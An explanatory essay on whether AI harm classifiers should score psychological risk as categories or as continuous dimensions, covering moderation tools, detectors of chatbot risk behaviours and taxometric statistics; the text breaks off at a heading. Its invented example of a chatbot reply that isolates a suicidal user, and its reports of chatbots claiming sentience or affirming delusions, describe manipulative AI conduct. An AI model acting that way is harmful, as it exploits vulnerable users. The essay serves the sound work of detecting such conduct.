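# Should AI harm classifiers model psychological risk as categories or continuous dimensions?

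## What a harm classifier reports, and where the choice arises

A harm classifier is a model that reads text from a user or an AI system and reports whether, or how strongly, the text shows a defined harm or risk. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to check conversations for signs of psychological trouble, such as suicidal thinking, delusions or growing dependence on the chatbot. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) cites an OpenAI count of more than 1.2 million users a week whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires operators of companion chatbots to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide).

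The law doesn't specify what form such a measurement should take. A classifier can sort messages into categories, which each message is either in or out of. It can also place them on a dimension, a scale on which messages differ by degree. Psychiatrists have argued for decades about the same choice in diagnosis.

### One message, four outputs

Suppose a user types, late in the evening: "I'm not going to do anything. But most nights I hope I just don't wake up." Clinicians call this passive suicidal ideation, a wish to be dead without a plan or an intention to bring it about. A classifier could return any of these (the numbers are invented too):

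- "yes", this message needs attention
- "suicidal ideation", a name from a list of harms
- level 2 on a scale from 1 to 4
- self-harm 0.95, intent to self-harm 0.30, delusion 0.02, violence 0.01

A user who had already chosen a date would also get a "yes." The name distinguishes this user from one with delusions, but not from the one who has chosen a date. The level distinguishes those two users. On the four-level scale that Krishnan and colleagues use, the lowest level covers mentions of suicide with no sign of personal risk, the second passive ideation, the third active thoughts with signs such as a method or access to means, and the fourth attempts and immediate danger. The row of scores looks the most informative, but it is the easiest output to misread.

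Statisticians call these forms of output binary, nominal, ordinal and continuous. A binary output has two possible values. A nominal output is one of several unordered classes, such as delusion and dependence. An ordinal output is a ranked level, but the distances between levels are not known to be equal. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for rating harms from AI, explains why a designer might use only ranks. Raters can agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and that financial loss is worse than a minor inconvenience, but still disagree about how much worse. A continuous output can take any value in a range, usually from 0 to 1.

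A multi-label classifier gives a separate yes or no, or a separate score, for every harm on its list, so one message can count as both self-harm and delusion. A nominal classifier can assign the message only one of those labels.

Ranked levels also make it possible to distinguish near misses from larger errors, whereas nominal classes treat all errors alike. Near misses are common. The largest model in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which grades text and images on five safety levels, chose the exact level 71.5% of the time and came within one level 96.6% of the time. Many systems combine these types of label. *BingoGuard* (2025) describes a moderation model that returns a binary label (safe or unsafe), a nominal topic and an ordinal severity level from 0 to 4.

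### Confidence and severity

A self-harm score of 0.95 usually means that the classifier has very high confidence that the text is about self-harm, not that the danger is 95 out of 100. The message about not waking up would score high because it is clearly about self-harm, however much danger the person who wrote it is in.

For comparison, another invented message reads, "Everything's sorted for Friday. Thank you for being so kind to me." The user may be going on holiday or saying goodbye before a suicide attempt. A reasonable classifier might score this message 0.4, but if the user is suicidal, the case belongs at the top of any severity scale. Staff working through a queue in order of score would reach this user second.

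Google's filters for its Gemini models give each harm category two separate scores, one for the probability that the content is harmful and one for how severe the harm might be, according to its guide *Safety and content filters*. In Google's sample of a blocked response, dangerous content has a probability score of 0.95 (high) and a severity score of 0.43 (medium). Customers who set the filters through Google's web console can use only the probability score.

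A score's name is not a reliable guide to what it measures. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock returns a "severity score" from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, but AWS's *Score definitions* ties a score of 1 to the closest match with the safety check's definition, which is nearer to confidence than to severity. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers use a model to grade chatbot responses on a four-level scale that combines how bad the worst outcome would be with how likely it is to happen in the world, which is separate from how sure the grader is. A response can reach the top level because the worst case is grave or because a moderate harm is very likely.

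A designer can also blend confidence and severity by accident, through averaging. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a project on moderation for Southeast Asian languages, labels its data by estimating a probability for each of five ordered levels, from safe to harmful. The levels get the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the score of a text *x* is the average of those values, each weighted by its probability:

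h(x) = Σ s_c · P(c | x)

Here s_c is the value of level c and P(c | x) is the probability that text x belongs to that level. A text that certainly belongs to the middle level scores 0.5, and so does a text with half its probability on "safe" and half on "harmful". The score therefore doesn't distinguish a mildly troubling text from one that is equally likely to be harmless or seriously harmful. The even spacing of the levels is also an assumption, since their ranks don't determine the distances between them.

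Even a score that represents confidence needs to be checked for calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 95% of the texts that score 0.95 will turn out to be what it predicted. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the most accurate moderation models in its tests, give less reliable confidence estimates than their accuracy would suggest. Even the best-calibrated model it tested was off by almost nine percentage points on average.

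A classifier's confidence can still hint at severity. Blatant cases are probably easier to recognise, so confidence often rises with severity. However, Krishnan and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation scores recover their four clinical levels poorly.

### What deployed tools return

OpenAI's *Moderation* is the guide to its moderation endpoint, a free service that checks text or images sent by developers. The endpoint is a multi-label classifier that returns one overall flag, a yes or no for each of 13 categories, and a score from 0 to 1 for each category, which OpenAI defines as the model's confidence. Three of the categories concern self-harm: content that promotes, encourages or depicts it, content in which the speaker expresses an intention to do it, and instructions for it.

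The message about not waking up fits none of the three categories neatly. It promotes nothing and depicts no act, and the user has denied any intent. A trained model does not apply definitions strictly and may well flag the message anyway, but the categories do not describe passive ideation. The accuracy figures in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) are also about detection, and the sheet has no figure for severity. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the model scores 0.84 for self-harm, 0.83 for intent and 0.67 for instructions.

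According to Microsoft's *Harm categories*, the company's Azure AI Content Safety service checks text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Several categories can apply at once, and each gets a severity level from 0 to 7, based on the consequences of showing the content. Microsoft's example for level 3 of self-harm is a person who describes self-loathing and thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. Its example for level 5 is an insult that tells someone to kill themselves. That order makes sense for deciding what a website should hide, but it is close to backwards for ranking who needs help.

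Llama Guard 4, a moderation model that Meta releases for others to run, has the simplest output of the three. When prompted in the format given in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it answers "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the codes of the hazard categories that the text violates, such as S11 for self-harm. It gives no level or score. Meta words the self-harm category as a rule that AI models should not create content that enables, encourages or excuses self-harm. This wording suits checking a chatbot's replies better than assessing a user's state of mind.

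These tools cover only one of the harms at issue here, self-harm. In its work on ChatGPT, OpenAI treats psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI as separate areas of concern. It built separate test sets for emotional reliance and for signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, but the public endpoint has no category for either.

### Four places to ask the question

The choice between categories and continuous dimensions can apply to the user's psychology, the labels in the training data, the model's output or the action the system then takes.

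| Place | A categorical answer | A dimensional answer |
|---|---|---|
| The psychological state | People with suicidal thoughts form a distinct group | Suicidal thinking runs by degrees through the population |
| The labels on training examples | Raters mark a message "ideation" or "none" | Raters grade a message from 1 to 4 |
| The model's output | A flag or a name | A level or a severity score |
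| The action | A crisis banner appears or does not | The response grows more urgent by degrees |

Only the structure of the psychological state is an empirical question. Psychologists use the term latent structure for the form of the unobserved variable behind their measurements. A real category in that variable is a taxon, as opposed to a group created by drawing a line on a continuum. Researchers test for taxa with taxometric analysis, a family of statistical procedures that has mostly found differences of degree. The labels, the output and the action are design decisions, and they do not have to match the structure of the state. For example, blood pressure varies continuously, but a doctor still makes a yes-or-no decision about prescribing a drug.

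A single system can switch between categories and continuous scores more than once. *SEA-Guard* converts five ordered levels into a continuous score, then divides that score at fixed points into three classes: safe, sensitive and harmful. Llama Guard 3, an earlier version of Meta's model, also writes "safe" or "unsafe", but Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page describes how to use the probability of the answer's first word-piece as an "unsafe" score and apply a threshold, the score at which a system changes what it does. A model trained on categories can therefore produce a continuous score without further training, but the score measures the model's confidence that the content is unsafe, and the model was not trained to estimate severity.

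Each change of form can lose information. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) tested small models that read both images and text on 600 pairs of scenes, one safe and one unsafe. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, gave the unsafe scene the higher score in 88% of pairs but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40%, so much of the ordering in its scores was lost in the labels. Something similar can happen between detection and action. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. A better scale in the classifier would do little for those users.

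### The short case for each side

One argument for categories is that a classifier's result may only decide whether to take a single action. Anthropic, for example, shows a banner with crisis resources when a classifier on its chatbot Claude detects possible suicidal ideation or fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. Because the banner is either shown or not, a fine scale helps only in choosing the threshold. A separate procedure in Anthropic's protocol calls for judging how specific and imminent a risk is, but it covers concerns that arrive by other routes, such as user reports.

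Categories also make a policy easier to audit. A reviewer can read a message, compare it with the rule "flag messages in which the speaker expresses an intention to self-harm", and dispute the result. A rule like "act above 0.7" gives the reviewer much less basis for a dispute. OpenAI also warns that policies built on its category scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model, so the same 0.7 threshold may catch different messages after an upgrade. The flags can change too, but the reviewer can still check them against the written definition, which stays the same.

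Some harms differ in kind. Emotional reliance does not become a delusion as it increases, but a single scale of "psychological risk" would treat the two as different amounts of the same thing. The right response can also depend more on the kind of harm than on its degree. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might refer imminent threats of serious violence against others to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy. This is a good argument against using one scale for everything, but not against using a separate scale within each kind of harm.

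If, on the other hand, most psychological differences are of degree, any line across them is the designer's invention, and the classifier gives every case on the same side the same label. Microsoft lets customers reduce its eight severity levels to four by merging neighbouring levels, so levels 2 and 3 are both reported as 2. Its level 2 example for self-harm is a sentence about Oedipus stabbing his eyes, and its level 3 example is the bereaved person asking for advice. On the four-level scale, no later stage can use the score to tell these two apart. Categories can also hide changes over time. If a user moves over a month from passive suicidal thoughts to a plan, a yes/no classifier returns "yes" every week, and the record doesn't show the change that matters most.

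The other, more practical argument for dimensions is that they allow a proportionate response. Krishnan and colleagues attach a response to each of their four levels: make resources available at the lowest, engage with the person and plan for safety at passive ideation, arrange prompt evaluation and limit access to means once the person is considering a method, and treat the highest as an emergency. A system without grades must either treat every disclosure as an emergency, which wears out reviewers and frightens off people who only wanted to talk, or respond mildly to everyone and miss the few in immediate danger. But this argument supports four ordered levels, not a continuous score. Krishnan and colleagues think risk itself is continuous and volatile, and they defend their ordinal scale only as the least structure that allows a proportionate response.

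## Choosing what to measure: the user's state, the text or the AI's behaviour

A label for "self-harm risk" can describe the user's state, the content of a text or the AI's behaviour. Krishnan and colleagues use four levels to grade the danger to the person writing. Microsoft's severity levels grade the consequences of showing a text to other people. Meta's self-harm rule covers what an AI model should not produce. A builder who doesn't choose between these will probably end up with labels that mix them. The choice also affects whether a yes-or-no label or a graded one works better.

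### One exchange, three answers

The user described earlier, who hopes most nights not to wake up, might get this reply from the chatbot: "I'm so glad you told me and nobody else. You don't need them. I'd be lonely if you stopped coming here."

The message still counts as passive suicidal ideation. As content the exchange is fairly mild, since a stranger who read it would find no method and no praise of suicide. The chatbot's conduct is bad: the reply steers the user away from other people and uses the chatbot's supposed loneliness to keep the conversation going. Changing the reply, or the reason for writing, changes some of these ratings and leaves others alone (the exchanges and ratings are invented):

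| Exchange | Danger to the writer | Harm to readers | The AI's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message about not waking up, with the clinging reply | Passive ideation | Low | Bad |
| The same message, with a reply that suggests a crisis line and a friend | Passive ideation | Low | Good |
| A forum moderator pastes in a post that glorifies suicide and asks whether to delete it, and the chatbot says yes | None visible | Very high | Good |

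Microsoft reserves its top self-harm level for content that endorses or glorifies suicide, so the moderator's message would probably score far above the suicidal user's. OpenAI warns that its moderation service can flag a chatbot's refusal or other safety-aware reply if it discusses harmful content. The service might therefore flag the reply with the crisis line but pass the clinging reply, which never mentions self-harm. It can at least score the user's input and the model's output separately, so a developer can tell which one triggered the flag.

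### What each target needs from a label

The user's state is the hardest of the three to label because it has to be inferred from the text, and two people can write the same sentence while being in very different degrees of danger. The right response depends on the degree of danger, which favours ordered levels, at least for suicide risk.

Even so, systems that read users' messages often begin with categories. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a classifier that labels each message as safe, self-harm or harm to others. A slower reasoning step then separates current risk from metaphor, exaggeration and accounts of the past. On Reddit posts about mental health, the system flagged 88% of risky posts and cleared 94% of safe ones. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a similar two-step check in Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. The check alone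 determines whether a crisis banner appears, so a user may see the banner while Ash calmly discusses a suicidal episode from years ago.

Content is easier to label because the text is all the evidence a rater needs. A website deciding what to hide can rate content on a scale of consequences without knowing anything about the writer.

The log also records the AI's conduct, which the developer can change. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports conduct separately from users' states. It gives the number of users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Separately, on a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, it scores 91% of the replies from a new version of GPT-5 as compliant with OpenAI's policy, against 77% for the previous version. The number of users showing these signs could rise because more people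 in distress had started using ChatGPT, even while the replies improved, and a single risk figure would hide that improvement.

An AI's conduct can be rated by degree. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude on scales from none to severe. They rated the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, because a transcript rarely shows what the user really values or does afterwards. They rated the user's vulnerability separately. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, and about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, signs of actual distortion became more common as vulnerability rose. A yes-or-no "vulnerable" label would have hidden that gradient. Part of the gradient may exist because the same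 model made all the ratings from the same transcripts.

Two of those scales also show how easily the targets mix. The distorted beliefs scale mainly describes what the AI does, and its severe level applies when the AI confirms a delusion. The distorted actions scale mainly describes how many decisions the user hands over. If scores on the actions scale rose, a developer couldn't tell whether the model or its users had changed.

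### Eight behaviours, each marked yes or no

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), who work at Microsoft, chose to measure only the AI's behaviour in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*. They argue that psychological harm may build up over many conversations and depends on the person. An affectionate reply that has no effect on one user may deepen another's isolation. A company's records don't show the user's circumstances or what happened later, so calling a single reply "harmful" would be a guess. A reader can, however, check whether the AI claims to have feelings in that reply. Labelling replies also means annotating less of what users write, which is more sensitive.

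They call such behaviours risk factors, much as smoking is a risk factor for heart disease: there is a plausible route to harm, but one instance doesn't show that any harm occurred. They picked eight that a reader can define narrowly and recognise in a single reply:

- claiming consciousness, including a wish for freedom or continued existence
- claiming human experience, such as a childhood or a sister
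- claiming a body, a physical location or senses
- claiming genuine emotions, beyond politeness such as "I'm happy to help"
- reinforcing attachment, by asking the user to stay or return for the model's own sake
- encouraging the user to replace people with AI
- promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence
- encouraging violations of someone else's privacy

The clinging reply would probably count as claiming emotions, reinforcing attachment and encouraging replacement, so this is a multi-label scheme.

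Labelled examples are scarce, so the team used software to generate 700 single prompts and 300 longer scenarios designed to provoke each behaviour, then ran the usable ones on several chatbots. A language model judged each reply three times against each of the eight definitions, and the majority vote became the label. This gave 47,062 replies and 373,873 yes-or-no labels. Only 2.7% of the labels, about 10,000, were positive, partly because each prompt targeted one behaviour but the model labelled every reply for all eight. A human annotator checked 2,959 labels, and the model's labels matched 92.4% of the time. Because there was only one annotator, the check doesn't measure how often people would agree with one another.

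The team compared four detectors. The linear model converts a reply into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, then weights those numbers to get a probability for each behaviour. The neural network starts from the same numbers but can learn more complicated patterns. The LLM judge is the labelling procedure run on new replies. The cascade runs the linear model first, with a threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of the positives in a development set. It sends only what the linear model flags to the LLM judge, and reports a behaviour only if the judge also detects it.

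In the results below, precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct, recall is the share of true cases that it flags, and F1 combines the two. All three are averages over the eight behaviours, measured on human-labelled replies that the team kept out of training.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neural network | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
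| LLM judge | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Cascade | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The cascade's lead over the judge is small, and the test set had only about 190 replies. The 73% reduction in calls to the judge is a firmer result. But the cascade outputs only yes or no, so there are no probabilities to check for calibration.

Every detector did worst on claimed emotions, with an F1 between 0.53 and 0.58. The difference between politeness and a claimed feeling may be a matter of degree, but a yes-or-no label requires a cutoff. The neural network trained on a graded target, the share of the judge's votes in favour, but it ranked replies no better than the linear model, which trained on the majority vote. Vote share measures agreement, not severity, so this result is little evidence of whether severity grades would help.

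### The detectors on real conversations

The most relevant real conversations come from people whom chatbots may have harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the logs of 19 users who reported such harm. It applies 28 codes to 391,562 messages, with separate codes for users and chatbots. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests newer chatbots on stretches of up to 20 messages from these logs.

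Akpinar and colleagues' detector cascade flagged at least one behaviour in 14.9% of 6,237 chatbot replies from DelusionEval and in 1.5% of 10,066 replies from WildChat, a large collection of more ordinary chatbot conversations. A useful detector should produce such a gap, but the gap isn't strong evidence that the cascade is useful, because Moore's team had picked the DelusionEval stretches for containing troubling behaviour.

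The WildChat figure is also puzzling. The cascade flags a reply only if the judge agrees, so it should rarely flag more replies than the judge alone, yet Akpinar and colleagues report a lower rate, 0.4%, for the judge. They also report that the cascade flagged no single behaviour in more than 0.2% of replies. The two totals may have been swapped, in which case the gap between the datasets is even wider.

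Neither rate is an estimate of how common the behaviours are, because nobody labelled the replies that the detectors did not flag. The team checked some of the flags. In a small public set from the delusion logs, 96.6% of the cascade's flags were correct, compared with 65.6% of the linear model's. In conversations with the companion app Replika, the estimates fell to 76.3% for the cascade and 38.1% for the linear model.

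The Replika data also raised a problem of definition. The LLM judge, used alone, flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a body, and most of those replies contained role-play stage directions between asterisks. Whether a character's hug counts as the model claiming a body depends on how such a claim is defined, and using a finer scale would not resolve that.

### Adding up replies over a conversation

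One flagged reply means little by itself. To see whether flags form patterns, Akpinar and colleagues calculated how often a behaviour recurs on the next turn, compared with how often it occurs overall:

lift = P(detected in the next reply | detected in this one) / P(detected in any reply)

A lift of 1 would mean that a detection doesn't help predict the next reply. If a behaviour occurs in 5% of replies, a lift of 4 means that it occurs in 20% of the replies that directly follow a detection. In DelusionEval, the lift ranged from about 3.6 for claimed emotions to 7.3 for reinforcing attachment, excluding privacy violations, which were too rare. Different behaviours also appeared in the same reply between 3.6 and 15.3 times more often than chance would predict.

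This could mean that a chatbot slides into a habit, but it could also mean that some conversations are more prone to the behaviour than others. Suppose half of all conversations contain a behaviour in 10% of their replies, at random, and the other half never contain it. The overall rate is 5%, the rate after a detection is 10%, and the lift is 2, although no reply influenced the next. The difference hardly matters for monitoring, because either way the flags carry enough information about the conversation as a whole to be worth adding up.

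A depression questionnaire works in a similar way. Someone may answer yes to a question about poor sleep because of a new baby, but the number of yeses across many questions gives a rough measure of how depressed the person is. Yes-or-no labels on replies can likewise produce a graded signal for a conversation. Akpinar and colleagues don't commit to a formula, but a simple one would be:

S = (1/T) Σₜ Σₖ wₖ · xₖₜ

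Here xₖₜ is 1 if the detector finds behaviour k in reply t and 0 if it doesn't, wₖ is the weight of that behaviour, and T is the number of replies. DelusionEval does something close to this for one behaviour at a time. Its judge scores how well a reply matches a behaviour on a scale from 0 to 10. Moore and colleagues convert that score to a yes or no and report the share of yeses, which can show changes that a single yes-or-no label can't. When they put 350 earlier messages before the test conversations, the rate at which a chatbot failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

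Adding up flags also protects against false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless conversation with 100 replies is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A rule that acts on any flag would therefore wrongly act on most such conversations. The chance of five or more false flags is only about 0.3%. These figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors will cluster, as the role-play flags did, so the protection is weaker.

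The formula depends on several unstated choices. With equal weights, an AI's claim to have a sister would count as much as telling someone to drop their friends. One sentence about missing the user can count twice, as emotion and as attachment. Dividing by T stops long conversations from scoring high just for being long, but it also reduces the effect of a bad final hour after weeks of harmless chat.

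OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes tracking a user's risk through short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A model writes the notes, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations when there is a serious safety concern. Unlike a running total of flags, the notes keep the content of a warning, such as the mention of a date. OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 39% in its tests of suicide and self-harm risk across conversations.

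Nobody has shown that these detections, singly or added up, predict what happens to users, and this is the largest gap in the Microsoft work. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge it and warn against using detections to judge particular users or conversations. For now, the totals are suitable for comparing model versions or monitoring a whole service over time, but the evidence needed to justify using them to interrupt one person's conversation doesn't exist yet.

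A classifier that sees only the AI's replies also can't detect some bad conduct. "That sounds like a wonderful plan" is harmless after a message about a holiday but dangerous after one about stopping medication. None of the eight behaviours covers this case.

### Thirteen scores and one scale

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) judged chatbot replies together with what the user had said. A language model played users with one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. The team ran each of the 30 combinations three times on nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A second model scored the chatbot's conduct from 1 to 10 on 13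 dimensions related to mental health, including enabling self-harm, encouraging dependence and showing stigma.

With 13 scores for every conversation, the team could ask how many separate things the scores were measuring. They used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from one conversation to the next:

PC1 = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₃z₁₃

Each z is one of the 13 scores, rescaled so that they all vary equally, and the squared weights must sum to 1. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and each later component is defined the same way.

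The first component accounted for 62.4% of the variation and ran from good therapeutic quality to concerning behaviour, flattery, reinforcement of unhealthy beliefs and support for risky actions. The second accounted for 8.5% and reflected the kind of harm, ranging from dependence, avoidance and reassurance to stigma and harm to others. The third accounted for 7.6% and separated harm to self from harm to others. Each of the 13 scores contributes an equal 7.7% of the total variation, so the first component accounts for as much variation as about eight scores, and the second for barely more than one.

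A single risk scale would have been nearly enough to rank conversations from best to worst, but not to decide what to fix. One of the 13 scores, for overall concerning behaviour, had a correlation of 0.97 with the first component. But conversations with manic or psychotic users tended towards the overt harms, and those with the other three groups towards dependence and reassurance. Two conversations with the same overall score could therefore need opposite changes, and Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that making a chatbot more empathetic to reduce one harm might increase dependence. They conclude that a profile describes risk better than a single score. How much a score varies is also a poor guide to its importance, because this analysis gives a rare and grave failure, such as encouraging suicide, no more weight than a common and minor one.

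The first component is probably larger than it should be. Two of the 13 scores are overall verdicts, so they overlap with the rest by design. The chatbots also differed greatly, which moves many scores together; Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, averaged close to the minimum for concerning behaviour. The audit's judge used one rubric for everything, so the scores may also reflect a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression affects every individual score. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found this effect in models that mark essays, and scoring each quality in a separate call halved it. A builder who wants to know whether several harms rise and fall together should score them separately first.

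The audit offers some support for combining ratings of individual turns. A conversation's average score over its turns had a correlation of 0.87 with a judge's score for the whole conversation. But the ten-point scale is less precise than it looks. When 27 doctors rated how concerning individual replies were, the correlation was only 0.41 between two doctors and 0.49 between a doctor and the model. Ten of the doctors named a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist.

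A strong first component doesn't show that risk is continuous. If the conversations fell into two separate groups, safe and disastrous, most of the scores would still move together and the analysis would still find one large component. The audit's clusters don't show that there are distinct kinds of risk either. The team used k-means to sort conversations by how concern changed over time, and reported four patterns: low throughout, rising slowly, rising early, and rising then recovering. But k-means always divides the data into as many groups as the analyst requests. The four groups scored only 0.32 on a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, so they may be convenient divisions of a continuum.

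## Testing whether a psychological difference is one of kind or degree

To find out whether people with a psychological problem form a real group, researchers need a test that can show either that they do or that they don't. Neither k-means nor principal component analysis can do this. The psychologist Paul Meehl began developing such a test in the 1960s to learn whether people vulnerable to schizophrenia were a real group, or "taxon", and circulated his methods in technical reports (Ruscio and Wang, *Taxometric Analysis*, 2022).

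These methods grew into taxometric analysis, which psychologists have since applied to topics as varied as depression and religious fundamentalism. They have usually found differences of degree, and suicide risk is one of the few possible exceptions.

### Why one measure isn't enough

The simplest test is to plot everyone's scores on one questionnaire and look for two humps, but this can give the wrong answer in either direction. Two distinct groups can produce a single hump. If the groups are the same size and their scores are bell-shaped with the same spread, the combined plot has two humps only when their averages are more than two standard deviations apart (a standard deviation is the usual measure of spread). A continuum can also produce two humps, for example if the questionnaire offers no answer between "never" and "all the time".

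Taxometric analysis therefore uses several indicators, which are scores that should all reflect the same latent variable. For suicide risk, they might be the strength of a person's wish to die, the amount of planning and the number of past attempts. If high-risk people are a taxon, the indicators correlate mainly because some people belong to the group and others don't, so they correlate only weakly among members alone or among non-members alone. If risk is a dimension, the indicators correlate at every level of risk.

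### MAMBAC in numbers

MAMBAC stands for "mean above minus below a cut". The analyst sorts people by one indicator, the input, and splits them into two groups at a cut. The analyst then takes the mean of a second indicator, the output, among people above the cut and subtracts the mean among those below. Repeating this at different cuts gives a curve.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 25 belong to a taxon. These members average 2 on the output, and the other 75 people average 0. Sorting the group by the input puts all 25 members at the top.

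- With the cut below the top 10 people, everyone above it is a member, so the average there is 2. Below it are 15 members and 75 others, who average 30/90, or 0.33. The difference is 1.67.
- With the cut below the top 25, the average is 2 above and 0 below, so the difference is 2.
- With the cut in the middle, the upper half contains 25 members and 25 others, who average 1. The lower half averages 0, so the difference is 1.

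For a dimension, suppose that both indicators follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of r. The difference at each cut is then:

difference = r · φ(z) / [p(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of people above the cut and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at the cut. The table leaves out the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 would halve every figure in the last column but wouldn't change the shape of the curve they form.

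| People above the cut | Difference with a 25% taxon | Difference on a dimension (times r) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.67 | 1.95 |
| Top 25% | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| Top 50% | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Top 75% | 0.67 | 1.70 |
| Top 90% | 0.56 | 1.95 |

With a taxon, the curve peaks where the cut matches the true boundary. With a dimension, the curve is dish-shaped because the difference is smallest in the middle and grows towards both ends.

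Real curves are harder to read. No indicator sorts people perfectly, and the errors flatten the peak. If the taxon is small, the peak moves to the far end of the curve, where a dimension's curve also rises. Skewed scores can distort the curve too, and measures of suicide risk are usually very skewed because most people score at or near zero.

Ruscio and Wang's software makes 50 cuts by default, beginning 25 people from one end and stopping 25 people from the other. It uses every indicator in turn as input and as output, so three indicators produce six curves, which the analyst usually averages.

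### Two more procedures

MAXEIG, short for "maximum eigenvalue", needs at least three indicators. The analyst again sorts people by one indicator, but then divides them into overlapping windows, each typically sharing 90% of its people with the next. Within each window, the analyst measures how strongly the remaining indicators vary together.

With two remaining indicators, that strength is simply their covariance, a measure of how far two scores rise and fall together. If the indicators are unrelated within each group, the covariance in a window is:

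covariance = q(1 − q) · D₁ · D₂

Here q is the share of taxon members in the window, and D₁ and D₂ are the differences between the two groups' averages on the two indicators. If both differences are 2, the covariance is 0 in a window with no members, 0.36 in a window with 10% members, 1 at 50%, and 0.36 again at 90%. The curve therefore peaks where the groups are most evenly mixed. If the trait is a dimension, there are no groups to mix, and the curve is roughly flat. With more than two remaining indicators, an eigenvalue, a number calculated from all their covariances, replaces the single covariance.

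L-Mode ("latent mode") uses factor analysis to combine all the indicators into one score per person, then checks whether the distribution of scores has two humps. Combining indicators increases the separation between the groups. For example, if three indicators each separate the groups by 1.25 standard deviations and are unrelated within them, the combined score separates the groups by 1.25 × √3, or about 2.17 standard deviations. Two groups of equal size would show a single hump on any one of these indicators but two humps on the combined score.

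Not all data are suitable for these procedures. Ruscio and Wang recommend a sample of at least 300 people. The suspected taxon should include at least 50 people and make up at least 10% of the sample. Each indicator should have at least four ordered values and separate the groups by at least 1.25 standard deviations. Within each group, the indicators should correlate with one another at no more than about 0.30. Data that are especially strong in one respect can make up for a weakness in another.

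### From curves to an index

Early researchers judged the curves by eye, comparing them with textbook examples made from tidy artificial data. An analyst who expected a taxon could easily see one. Analysts now simulate two comparison datasets for each study, one from a population of two groups and the other from a continuum. Both match the real data's sample size, the distribution of each indicator and the correlations between indicators. Analysts run the same procedures on all three datasets to see what curves each structure would produce with indicators as skewed as the real ones.

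The comparison curve fit index (CCFI) measures which simulated curve is closer to the real one. Ruscio, Carney and colleagues (2017), in *Using the Comparison Curve Fix Index (CCFI) in Taxometric Analyses*, give the formula:

CCFI = RMSR_d / (RMSR_d + RMSR_c)

RMSR, the root-mean-square residual, is roughly the typical distance between the points of two curves. RMSR_d is the distance from the real curve to the dimensional one, and RMSR_c is the distance from the real curve to the categorical one. If RMSR_d is 0.30 and RMSR_c is 0.10, the CCFI is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 0.75, which favours a taxon. If the distances were reversed, it would be 0.25, which favours a dimension. The index measures only relative fit, so a real curve equally close to both simulated curves gets the same 0.5 as one equally far from both.

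Analysts average the index over several procedures and treat values near 0.5 as ambiguous. In earlier simulations that Ruscio and colleagues cite, a single dividing line at 0.50 identified the right structure 98.0% of the time. Setting aside the 5.2% of results between 0.45 and 0.55 raised accuracy to 99.4%. But every simulated dataset had one of the two structures, so these figures don't show how the index behaves on data with some third structure. According to Ruscio and Wang, a wider ambiguous band, from 0.40 to 0.60, eliminates most errors, while the narrower one leaves fewer results undecided but allows more errors. Researchers use both bands, and some findings on suicide risk depend on which one they choose.

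The analyst also has to guess the taxon's size to simulate the categorical data. A CCFI profile repeats the analysis for sizes from 2.5% to 97.5% of the sample to avoid relying on one guess. If there is a taxon, the index should peak near its true size.

Taxometric work still requires some judgement, even with the index. Researchers choose the indicators and decide whom to exclude, and Ruscio and colleagues warn that these choices leave room for confirmation bias.

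### The record across psychology

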